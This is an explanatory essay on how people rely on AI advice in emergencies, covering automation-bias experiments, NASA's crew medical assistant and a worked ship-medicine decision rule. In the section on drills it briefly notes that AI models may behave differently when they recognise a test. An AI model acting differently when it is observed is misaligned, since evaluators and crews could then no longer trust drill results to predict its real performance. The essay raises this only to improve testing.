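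People's losses could be compared with those under the best policy for someone who cannot judge individual answers. With the assistant that is right 95% of the time, that policy is to stay on course whenever it recommends the antibiotic, and the losses are equivalent to 50 unnecessary diversions per 100 cases. With the one that is right 80% of the time, the best policy is to divert every time, and the losses are 80 instead of 200, as in the earlier examples. The smallest amount of feedback that brought people's losses close to 50 and 80 would be enough. The researchers should also count accepted right and wrong answers separately, because a group could reduce its losses by becoming more cautious about everything.

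Such a study would have to be large. If each person made one final decision, detecting a difference between 60% and 70% acceptance would take about 350 people in each group. Having each person make 20 decisions would reduce that number, but by less than a factor of 20, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

If ten practice cases with full feedback worked nearly as well as 160, a shipping company could complete the training in an afternoon. If people who only read the assistant's test score did equally well, the company could skip the practice and post the score beside the screen. If people still stayed on course even after 160 cases with an assistant that is wrong one time in five, the company would have good reason to decide in advance when the ship must divert.

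## Does trust built in routine use hold in an emergency?

Suppose the crew member's ship has asked the assistant 1,000 questions, and a team ashore has told her which answers were right. With this full feedback, which most users never get, her trust should match the assistant's record. Her trust may still be wrong in an emergency, because she will be asking a different kind of question, which the assistant may answer less reliably. She will also be frightened and short of time, and may not treat its answer as she would treat a routine one about the fuel pump.

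### A record made mostly of routine questions

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 questions were routine, and the assistant got 98% of them right. The other 50 came from emergencies, and it got 60% of those right. Its overall record would be 961 right answers out of 1,000, or 96.1%. Based on that figure, the crew member would expect about two wrong answers to the next 50 emergency questions, when she should expect 20.

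The difference changes what she should do about the sick man. An error rate of 3.9% is well below her limit of one in eleven (about 9%), so she would stay on course. But if the assistant's advice to give an antibiotic is wrong as often as its other emergency answers, the error rate is 40%, more than four times her limit, and she should not stay on course.

She is unlikely to notice the problem from the overall record, because it hardly changes however bad the emergency answers are:

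| Emergency answers that are right | Overall record |
|---|---|
| 98% | 98.0% |
| 80% | 97.1% |
| 60% | 96.1% |
| 30% | 94.6% |
| 0% | 93.1% |

On most ships, emergencies probably make up fewer than one question in 20, which would make the problem even harder to see. Scoring emergencies separately would reveal it, but one crew will rarely have enough of them to score. An assistant that is right in 60% of emergencies has a 22% chance of getting the first three right, after which the crew might consider it excellent.

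Something similar happened in the experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, shows that students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But the aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only their gauges. The totals favored the aid but were a poor guide to what happened when it failed.

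### What drills can show

A company can test the assistant before a real emergency by giving it made-up ones, or old ones from hospital records, and checking how often it is right. An assistant that is right 60% of the time has an 8% chance of passing five such drills in a row (0.6⁵) and a 0.6% chance of passing ten.

| How often the assistant is right | Passes 5 drills in a row | Passes 10 in a row | Passes 32 in a row |
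|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 52% |

Ten drills are therefore enough to expose a very bad assistant, but one in nine assistants that are right 80% of the time, which is too low for the crew member, would also pass. Requiring 32 tests without a mistake, as her limit does, would fail nearly all of those assistants. But an assistant that is right 98% of the time would also fail almost half the time. It would pass the longer test, which allows one mistake in 51 cases, 73% of the time.

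These figures hold only if the drills resemble the emergency. Suppose five of the ten drills are textbook cases, on which the assistant is right 95% of the time, and the other five are as hard as a real emergency. An assistant that is right on 60% of real emergencies would then pass all ten drills 6% of the time instead of 0.6%, because the five easy drills add almost nothing to the test. If all ten were textbook cases, it would pass 60% of the time.

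Drills can also differ from emergencies because everyone knows they are coming. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* reports a surprise test of the emergency steps that airline pilots have to know by heart. The test was unannounced because pilots typically study these steps only before a scheduled check, every six or 12 months, so their performance in the check may not reflect how they would do months later. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a drill is better evidence if it looks like ordinary use.

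### When an untrained person describes the patient

A medical exam question usually includes the symptoms that matter, in the right words, but the crew member has to decide what to mention. *MedDialBench* (2026), which tests how well models diagnose simulated patients who behave in difficult ways, cites a study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The study's title suggests that a model can know a good deal of medicine without being much help to the people who consult it.

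Suppose an assistant is right in 95 of 100 cases when it has a doctor's full description, so its developer can truthfully call it 95% accurate. A crew member describing the same cases leaves out the decisive sign, such as a rigid belly, in 40 of them, and the assistant is right in half of those. It is then right in only 77 cases overall. If she also misreads or disregards one in ten of the right answers, she acts on about 69 of them.

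A drill for the ship should therefore have someone play the patient and continue until the crew member acts. Testers could repeat each case with a doctor's description of the patient to find where the answers go wrong. If the assistant does well with the doctor's description but badly with the crew member's, it may need to ask her more questions before it answers. If it gives her good answers but she acts wrongly, the more likely cause is its wording or the company's training.

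### The engine fire that was not there

A user may be less careful in an emergency, even if the assistant is just as reliable as in routine use. The best-known evidence comes from pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated trips in which the automation sometimes failed or gave wrong instructions. One such event was the false engine fire alert mentioned earlier.

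According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. As the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would also show an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut the engine down, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that it would be safer to leave it running if there were no other signs of fire.

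*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that some pilots also recalled several indicators confirming the fire and gave these as their reason for shutting the engine down, although none of the indicators had been present. An investigator who relied on the pilots' accounts would have concluded that they had checked.

By their own standard, which they knew before take-off, the pilots' decision to shut down the engine was a mistake. Acting first and checking later might have been reasonable, since a needless shutdown does less harm than an unextinguished fire, but the pilots did not give that reason for their decision.

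The experiment doesn't show that the emergency caused the mistake, because it had no version without an emergency for comparison. The machine does seem to have mattered. Aviation Today also reports an experiment by other researchers in which 75% of crews with automatic fault-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Both groups faced an emergency, so an emergency alone cannot explain the difference.

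Reminding people to check did little even when nobody was in danger. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked on the flight task alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference, nor did the order to verify or the word on the screen. Explaining to students how people come to follow a wrong instruction reduced the number to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

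Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not help significantly either. Mosier reports that pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But these pilots may simply have been more careful people.

### Following a faulty robot through smoke

A simulated fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology came closer to frightening people. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes the experiment, in which Paul Robinette and his colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

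The volunteers then sat in the conference room with the door closed, filling in a survey and reading an article. The researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was marked with exit signs. Robinette said that all of the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed before.

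This is more surprising because other research shows that people in fires often ignore a nearby emergency exit and go back to the entrance they know. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that people short of time may have seen the robot as an authority. If so, the emergency increased reliance. But the experiments differed in more than the smoke. A fair test would use the same robot and building for all volunteers and expose only half of them to smoke.

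Volunteers also had some reason to follow the robot. They could assume that a robot built for emergencies could find the way out even if it had trouble finding a conference room, just as a crew member might overlook the assistant's mistake about a fuel pump. The robot's earlier mistakes were on a different kind of task, and volunteers had no good evidence about how it would do in a fire. The back exit did exist.

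### Whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, collected 12 decisions from each of 558 people, compared with one per person in the simulated fire. For each decision, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as containing enemies and half civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

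The robot introduced itself as fallible, but its advice was random. It disagreed with participants half the time, and they never found out who was right.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people, laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

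In the online experiment, people who heard the robot disagree did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the second, a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, much as a chatbot would, still changed people's answers 65% of the time.

Uncertainty explains much of this. In the first experiment, people who changed their answer had been 49% confident in it on average, compared with 66% for people who kept theirs. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 out of 5). Someone who is half sure and assumes that a purpose-built machine does better than chance has good reason to switch. People also made only twelve decisions, which was too few to tell from how often the robot agreed with them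 that it was useless.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust in life-or-death decisions, but they acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful. The task shows how people who are unsure treat a machine's advice when a story raises the stakes. Holbrook and colleagues suspect real combat or triage would make people trust a machine more, because people under strain look for something to act with, but they did not test this.

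In contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military dilemmas, found scepticism among people with military experience. Participants often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None mentioned following the robot's advice blindly. However, people tend to resist machines on moral questions anyway. The evidence is also what participants wrote about their own reasoning, and the pilots' accounts of theirs were reassuring too.

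### More reliance, or worse judgement?

Stress could change how people use advice in several ways, which researchers can't distinguish just by counting how often people follow it. In the invented figures below, an assistant gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones in 100 emergencies.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 54 | 24 | 78 |
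| Stress raises reliance | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Stress lowers reliance | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Stress makes reliance less discriminating | 47 | 31 | 78 |

The user in the last row accepts as many answers as the calm user, but she is no longer more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. An experimenter who recorded only the total number of accepted answers would conclude that stress had no effect.

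Time pressure seems to have a similar effect on people who have evidence to check. In a 2007 study that Mosier summarises, pilots diagnosed faults with and without time pressure. They generally took longer and checked more when their indicators conflicted, as they should. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed faults less accurately, and these effects were worse when the indicators conflicted. The study was about reading instruments, not taking a machine's advice, but wrong advice is more likely to go unnoticed if nobody checks the instrument that contradicts it.

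An emergency also adds work. The crew member has to keep the man still, find the drugs and answer the captain while she reads. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reported complacency under this kind of load.

High stakes may instead make people more willing to check, as they perhaps did when officials looked again at the report on the Chinese ship. But those officials had time to check. Danger at sea usually leaves little time, so people could be less able to check even if they are more willing.

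People's stated trust is a poor guide to which effect is stronger. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. In one, people trusted AI advice less than human advice when the risk was high, but the risk changed their stated trust more than their actual reliance. In another, people's trust ratings fell further than their reliance after the AI made mistakes. Skitka's students showed the same gap. They thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%), yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong ones, even though they knew their gauges were always accurate.

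There are only six studies, and only one deliberately introduced mistakes. The two on ChatGPT did not measure whether people changed their behaviour after an error. Most of the evidence that emergencies distort reliance on language models therefore comes from older machines, which gave an alarm or pointed to a door. A language model's answers also include reasons, and nobody in these experiments had to read three paragraphs during an emergency. A user who did might skim the reply for the instruction and miss a warning in the second paragraph, but that is a guess.

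On current evidence, hurry probably makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they have something to check, and it is unclear whether fear makes them more reliant overall. The crew member has less of this ability to lose than a pilot does. She could not tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one when she was calm, so stress cannot make her much worse at it. But stress could still stop her from taking the man's temperature or remembering when to divert.

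### How far simulations bear on real danger

The participants in these experiments were not in mortal danger, and most of them knew it. Pilots know that a crash in a simulator will not hurt them. Volunteers in a university building may guess that the smoke is part of the study and that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into a fire. Following the robot would then be stronger evidence that they trust the university than that they trust robots.

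Real danger could make people rely on a guide more than they did in the experiments, or less. Someone who believes a fire is real may follow any guide, or may run for the door she knows. There are only hints that participants took the experiments seriously. In the strike simulation, for example, participants who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies, which suggests that they disliked firing even in a game.

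The pilots' results are probably the most transferable. They were doing their own job, with familiar displays and a procedure they knew, so the simulator reproduced most of the real situation except the fear. The students were doing an unfamiliar job for course credit. But the pilots had five other indicators and extensive training, while the crew member has a thermometer and a basic course. The pilots' failure to check therefore doesn't show what someone with almost nothing to check would do.

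### What would settle it

The easier of the two questions to answer is whether the assistant does worse in emergencies. Testers could score one fixed version on routine questions and on emergencies from hospital records, with people like the crew member describing the patients. A drop from 98% to 60% is large enough to detect with a few dozen emergencies.

Showing that the drills resemble real emergencies would take longer. The fleet would have to record every real emergency, find out from a hospital what was wrong with the patient, and compare the results with the drills. A few cases could expose a serious mismatch. If the assistant was right in 95% of the drills and real emergencies are no harder, it should make four or more mistakes in its first ten real emergencies only about once in a thousand times. If it did make that many, the company should stop relying on the drills. Ten right answers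 would be much weaker evidence that the drills are realistic, just as ten passed drills are weak evidence that the assistant is reliable.

To test the user's half of the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work calmly or under pressure, and give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice from a language model. They should vary the time limit and the stakes separately, count how many right and how many wrong answers people accept, and record what people check instead of asking them. If each person judged one wrong answer, each group would need about 150 people for a good chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 75%. The participants should be seafarers or others with similar training, and some should have nothing useful to check the advice against, because stress may affect those people differently.

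No ethics committee would let researchers put a crew in real danger, so evidence for the last step has to come from accidents and near misses. A ship's computer could log what the crew asked, what the assistant advised, which measurements the crew entered and what the crew did next. The logging would need to be automatic, given what the pilots remembered about the fire. If crews followed wrong advice about as often in real emergencies as the same crews did in unannounced drills, companies could use drills to predict how the assistant would perform and how people would treat its answers.

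## AI assistants for crews cut off from outside help

Astronauts returning from Mars may lose contact with Earth for three weeks, and no repair could restore it sooner. NASA has been testing an AI medical assistant for crews in that position.

A crew cut off from outside help lacks most of what protects other users from a wrong answer. The crew cannot ask anyone else, may not learn for weeks whether the answer was right, and cannot send a patient to hospital if it was wrong. According to NASA, a sick astronaut can get from the International Space Station to Earth within hours, but a crew in deep space has no quick way home.

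An isolated crew also sees too few patients to learn much from experience about how reliable its assistant is. Suppose a crew asks the assistant about a medical problem once a month and knows of no mistake after a year. By the formula behind the rule of three, twelve right answers are still consistent with an error rate of up to 22%, more than twice the crew member's limit of one in eleven. Some mistakes may also have gone unnoticed. If a doctor later confirmed the diagnosis in only seven of the twelve cases, the upper bound rises to 35%. To show that the error rate is within her limit, the crew member would need 32 right answers in a row. At one consultation a month, that would take two years and eight months, even if the assistant recommended the antibiotic every time.

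### Delays and blackouts

Near the Moon, contact with Earth is slow but mostly available. In *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, Ejenta, a company working with NASA, expects round-trip delays of 5 to 14 seconds on the Artemis lunar missions. The Moon can also block the signal. NASA had planned for about 40 minutes without radio contact during the Artemis II crew's pass behind it in April 2026. Later missions are due to land near the lunar south pole, where the terrain makes blackouts a recurring problem, as Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson note in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*.

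Getting outside help is much harder on a Mars mission. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delays for four possible missions leaving Earth in 2039. A radio signal takes up to 22 minutes each way, so a crew could wait 44 minutes for the answer to a question.

On each of these missions, the Sun also comes between the crew and Earth. Charged particles around the Sun distort radio signals that pass close to it, so contact fails before the Sun blocks the line. McBrayer and colleagues assumed that the link would fail within two degrees of the Sun. Crews on long stays would then lose contact for about 13 days while at Mars, and crews on short stays would lose it for 20 or 21 days, a couple of months after leaving Mars. The length of the gap depends heavily on the radio band. For Mars itself, the average gap is about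 three days if the signal fails at one degree from the Sun, and 67 days if it fails at ten. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun could carry messages around it, but they would take about five minutes longer each way.

A communication delay does less harm than a blackout. If an astronaut's abdominal pain worsens over eight hours, the crew can exchange about ten messages with a doctor on Earth, even at the longest delay. That is enough for a second opinion, though too slow to help someone who is choking. Asking 20 questions one at a time would take the doctor almost 15 hours, but an assistant on board could ask them all and send the answers in a single message. The crew would then rely on the assistant to ask sensible questions, which doctors can check before launch, rather than to make the diagnosis.

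During the blackout, the crew is in the same position as the crew member on the ship, except that it has no harbour to go to. The journey home takes six to twelve months, and a crew on a long stay may first have to wait most of a year or more for the planets to be in the right positions.

### NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant

NASA and Google built a prototype for crews cut off from outside help, called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. A crew medical officer is the astronaut in charge of the others' health, who may not be a doctor. Kelly (2025), in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, says the developers trained the system on spaceflight literature and early results "showed promise for reliable diagnoses". NASA's slides include figures, which the announcement does not.

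The testers used a type of practical exam given in medical schools, in which examiners use a checklist to mark how a candidate handles a simulated patient. A volunteer played the crew medical officer and consulted the assistant, and three physicians, one of them an astronaut, marked the exam. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain (pain in the side between the ribs and the hip). The assistant did worst on flank pain, the closest of the three to the crew member's problem.

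These scores measure performance across a whole clinical exam, not just the share of correct diagnoses, although Jacobs calls them "diagnostic accuracy" in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*. Earlier slides by Nelson and colleagues list the exam's six parts as introduction, history, physical exam, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication. If the parts carried equal marks, an assistant that got all of the clinical reasoning wrong and everything else right would score 83%, more than the real one scored for ear pain. An assistant could also make the right diagnosis and still score 74%. Nelson and colleagues say in their abstract that the real assistant did better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes had trouble with complex cases.

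Even if all three diagnoses were right, so few cases would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 63%. The examiners' marks correlated well (0.74 or higher for each pair), but this shows only that they rose and fell together. Marks that were always ten points lower than another examiner's would still correlate perfectly with them.

It is also unclear how far the scores apply to a spacecraft. In the earlier tests, Google's Gemma 2 scored 75% and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 78.5%. The hardware could not run the largest models, so the testers used the smallest Llama, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The later slides list three sizes of Llama, up to 405 billion parameters, without identifying which one earned the scores they report. If it was the largest, a crew with a small computer cannot count on the same result. But both models date from 2024, and a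 newer one of the same size would probably do better.

The developers have since connected the assistant to a portable ultrasound scanner. In a demonstration described by Ejenta, the assistant guided someone playing the medical officer through a case of flank pain, including a scan to look for a kidney stone. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) reports a successful test of the scanner in a simulated mission and a plan to add UpToDate, a medical reference database. A scan gives the crew evidence that nobody could get from a typed description. But if the assistant also interprets the image, the crew relies on it for that interpretation as well as for guidance through the case.

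The original prototype needed a connection to computers on Earth. By June 2026, NASA was testing a version that runs without one, as Tarre (2026) reports in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*. The software company Red Hat, whose software runs the models, says the tests use a copy of a computer now aboard the space station. The software packages each model to run the same way on different machines, which should make it easier to fly exactly the version that passed the tests. The next step is a demonstration to NASA's leadership.

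Neither Red Hat nor Tarre gives an accuracy figure for the offline version. The NASA slides cover three complaints and give no error rate for diagnoses. None of these accounts compares medical officers who have the assistant with those who have only printed procedures, or counts how often people follow its wrong answers. Ejenta says nobody uses the prototype for operational decisions and that NASA "is not developing actual in-flight software".

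Google and NASA are also working on a robot to help the medical officer. According to TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions*, the robot found and moved a medical bag in 85% of attempts. People would still make the diagnosis and choose the treatment.

### Designing for trust on a long mission

Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025), at the Royal College of Art in London, studied what would lead astronauts to trust such an assistant. *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight* draws on interviews with 25 specialists, including flight surgeons, engineers and people from astronaut training. In workshops, specialists then acted out medical problems on a Mars mission, with one of them playing the assistant, and recorded how trust changed.

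In one scenario, an astronaut who has slept badly becomes confused but hides it because he worries about his medical privacy. The assistant detects odd sleep data and, when he refuses to discuss it, alerts the medical officer. Wojdecka and colleagues conclude that astronauts should be able to consult the assistant privately, and that the crew should agree before launch on when it will tell the others. This could make the assistant more reliable as well as more trusted, because it can't diagnose symptoms that astronauts hide from it.

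They also recommend that crews build trust in the assistant during training, including practice emergencies, and that the assistant explain what went wrong after a mistake. In urgent situations, they recommend that it show only the most essential information.

The workshops did not test whether these design proposals work. Some role-plays replaced the diagnosis with "Condition A and B" to keep the discussion on trust, so the players could not show whether they would catch a wrong diagnosis. Wojdecka and colleagues say crews should trust a system only if it deserves their trust. A crew can learn whether it does from practice emergencies, but only if the trainers know the right answers and reveal them. Another proposal is to let astronauts customise the assistant's personality and to make it a pleasure to use, which could raise trust without making the assistant more reliable. In the experiment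 by Yazan and colleagues, a warm and friendly style made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

The most ambitious proposal is an assistant that also assesses the astronaut. In *Transdisciplinary Design of Trust-Driven Clinical Decision Support Interface for Cyber-Physical Human Teams*, Wojdecka and Platt consider the astronaut's trust in the assistant, the assistant's estimate of whether the astronaut is fit for the task, and its confidence in its own data. In the later paper, an assistant that finds the astronaut exhausted or in pain would simplify the display, give more direct instructions and do more of the work itself. That seems sensible for someone who cannot take in a page of text, but the display should keep at least one reason for doubt, because the astronaut is then least able to think of any herself.

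Bensch and colleagues interviewed three astronauts and 12 other specialists at the European Space Agency's astronaut centre. The interviewees wanted an assistant that works offline, and several doubted that current ones were good enough. One engineer said that things in space have to work "ten times out of ten". An assistant that answered ten out of ten test questions correctly could still have an error rate of up to 26%. An instructor would keep assistants in a supporting role until their answers were reliable, and a scientist said that in a life-threatening situation "you want precise answers".

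### What a crew can check before it leaves

Three hikers who had used Google's Gemini to plan their climb had to be rescued from Mount Shasta in California, news outlets reported in September 2026. The local sheriff's office said Gemini had advised them to take far less food and water than they needed, according to Android Authority's *Hikers found out the hard way why you shouldn't trust AI* (2026).

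The climbers left camp at 3 a.m., expecting an eight-hour climb. The standard advice on Mount Shasta is to turn around if you have not reached the summit by noon. They reached it at about 7 p.m. Digital Trends reports that they then lost the route in the dark and ended up in the wrong canyon. One of them had injured his knee. They spent the night in a steep gully, and rescuers reached them the next morning.

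The hikers could have checked Gemini's advice before leaving home with one call to the local ranger station, as the sheriff's office recommends. Halfway up the mountain, the only way to find out that they had too little water was to run short of it. Before it sails, a crew can likewise get outside help to check an AI assistant's answers to every question it can foresee.

Neither news report quotes what the hikers asked or what Gemini replied, and a shortage of water does not explain how they lost the route. The quantities might have been enough for eight hours. Turning around at noon would probably have prevented most of the trouble, and it requires only a watch. But such a rule protects only people who know it and keep to it when the summit looks close.

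*How Microsoft Azure AI Services are Helping Astronauts Prepare for Deep Space Exploration*, a Microsoft blog post (jclopez, 2025), describes a system that summarises the research on a medical condition, including how to diagnose and treat it. Four NASA clinicians reviewed its summaries for appendicitis, pancreatitis and respiratory failure, and found them essentially equivalent to ones that people had written without AI. Doctors can check a summary about appendicitis years before launch, but nobody can determine in advance whether a particular astronaut will have it, and the crew may have to make that diagnosis during a communications blackout.

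### Preparing for the abdominal pain

The rest of the crew member's case is constructed. The numbers are invented, and doctors would have to choose the medical signs.

Before the ship sails, the company installs one version of the assistant on the ship's computer and does not change it during the voyage. Its standing instructions also stay fixed, because "Prompt is EVERYthing" (from one of the NASA slides).

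Testers then try that version on abdominal pain, using cases from hospital records. An actor plays each patient, and someone with the crew member's level of training examines him and types the description. The testers have decided in advance to count the answers given with at least 95% confidence separately. They continue until the assistant has recommended the antibiotic 100 times:

| Stated confidence | Antibiotic recommended | Wrong | Error rate |
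|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Below 95% | 40 | 11 | 27.5% |
| All | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The overall error rate of 12% is above the crew member's limit of about 9%. The confident answers had one mistake in 60, so the upper bound on their error rate is 7.7%, below the limit.

The crew member also practises on six cases, two of which the assistant gets wrong. In one, the patient's belly goes hard four hours after the assistant gives a reassuring answer, and the crew member has to notice and tell the captain to turn the ship. Her trainers tell her the assistant's real error rates afterwards, because seeing two mistakes in six cases would otherwise make her too suspicious of it. On a later day, they run another drill without warning.

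At sea, the computer keeps a separate record for each kind of problem. After a year, it has recorded 40 answers about the fuel pump and 12 about medical problems, mostly skin infections and toothache. None are about abdominal pain, so the only record she can use for the sick man is from the tests ashore.

### How the assistant should word its answer

She examines the man at 14:00, before consulting the assistant. His belly is soft and his temperature is 37.4 degrees. She types this in with his other symptoms, and the assistant replies, "Give the antibiotic. I am 96% sure he does not need a surgeon. If his belly becomes hard or his temperature goes above 38.5, do not rely on this advice. Turn towards the harbour now and examine him again at 18:00."

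The recommendation comes first because she may act before reading further, so it must reflect how bad a mistake would be as well as which diagnosis is most likely. If the assistant were only 80% sure, the antibiotic would probably still be enough, but the reply should begin "Go to the harbour" because a 20% risk is more than twice her limit.

The assistant then gives its confidence as a number, which she can compare with the card beside the screen. According to the card, figures of 95% or more have passed the tests and lower figures have not.

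The reply should next name a sign that would show the advice to be wrong. She must be able to observe it with her hands and a thermometer while the harbour is still within reach. A blood test that the ship cannot do would be useless, and so would a sign she has already reported, because the assistant has already taken it into account. The reply should not suggest that the absence of the sign proves the advice right.

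The last part is the safest reversible step she can take, which here is turning towards the harbour. Even if she misunderstands everything else, the ship will be getting closer to a surgeon.

The experiments on hedges and confidence labels support parts of this format, but the whole format would still need a trial against an ordinary reply. The trial would involve people like the crew member and count how many right answers and how many wrong answers they accept in each format.

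### Four views of the same patient

At 18:00 she examines him again, which gives her new evidence. She should not count the 14:00 examination again, because the assistant's answer already includes it. In the hospital records, 79 of the 88 patients who needed only the antibiotic still had a soft belly and no high fever after four hours, as did 5 of the 12 who needed a surgeon. A patient who passes the examination therefore has about a 6% chance of needing a surgeon.

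The four views of what could justify acting on the answer would send the ship in different directions:

| What she knows at 18:00 | Tested record | Her own check | Tested confidence | Limit on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% sure, belly soft | Harbour | Resume course | Resume course | Harbour |
| 80% sure, belly soft | Harbour | Resume course | Harbour | Harbour |
| 96% sure, belly hard | Harbour | Harbour | Resume course | Harbour |

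Going by the tested record, the crew heads for harbour because the assistant is wrong in 12% of these cases. If the company had posted a single error rate for all medical questions, such as 4%, the crew would have stayed on course by the same reasoning, so the record has to be specific to the complaint. Under the limit, the crew may not rely on the assistant's advice to sail on while a harbour is in reach, even if the error rate is 4%.

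Suppose again that missing a patient who needs a surgeon is ten times as bad as an unnecessary diversion, and ignore the hours lost by turning. For 100 patients like those in the tests, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Patients needing a surgeon missed | Unnecessary diversions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail on whenever the assistant says so | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Always divert (tested record, or limit) | 0 | 88 | 88 |
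| Sail on if the later examination is clear | 5 | 9 | 59 |
| Sail on if confidence is 95% or more | 1 | 29 | 39 |
| Sail on only if both hold | 0.4 | 35 | 39 |

The company requires a clear examination as well as high confidence because confident answers may be wrong more often than they were in the test. Their estimated error rate of 1.7% comes from only 60 answers, and the true rate could be as high as 7.7%. At that rate, relying on confidence alone would do 46 units of harm among those 60 patients, and adding the examination would reduce it to about 25. If the 1.7% estimate is accurate, the examination seems to gain nothing, but requiring it has almost no downside.

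The boat's rule is to turn towards the harbour as soon as anyone has serious abdominal pain, and to resume course only if the assistant was at least 95% sure and the examination four hours later is clear. Sudden relief from pain does not count as improvement, because it can follow a burst appendix. The captain and the crew member both know the rule before they sail, so neither has to argue for it when someone falls ill.

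If the last harbour were already out of range, the rule about diverting would not apply. The crew would follow the assistant's choice of treatment as long as the assistant had done better in the tests than people with the crew member's training. An astronaut treating a patient near Mars is always in that situation. She can re-examine him and change the treatment if the warning sign appears, but she cannot protect him by diverting.

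### When the link returns

At 18:00 the man's belly is hard. The assistant was 96% sure, and the crew member does not know why it was wrong, but the rule does not require her to. The ship keeps going, and a surgeon removes his appendix the next morning.

When the link comes back, the computer sends the company the full record of the consultation. Doctors ashore get the diagnosis from the hospital and mark the answer wrong. They also go through the year's 12 other medical consultations and mark each one right, wrong or unknown. Seven are right, and the other five stay in the record as unknown so that nobody later counts them as successes.

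The review comes too late to help this patient, but it can help later ones. The company now knows that the assistant was wrong in two of its 61 confident recommendations of the antibiotic. This raises the upper bound on the error rate for such recommendations from 7.7% to about 10%, which is over the limit. Until the testers have run more cases, the card beside the screen on every ship in the fleet should tell crews to go to the harbour, however sure the assistant is.
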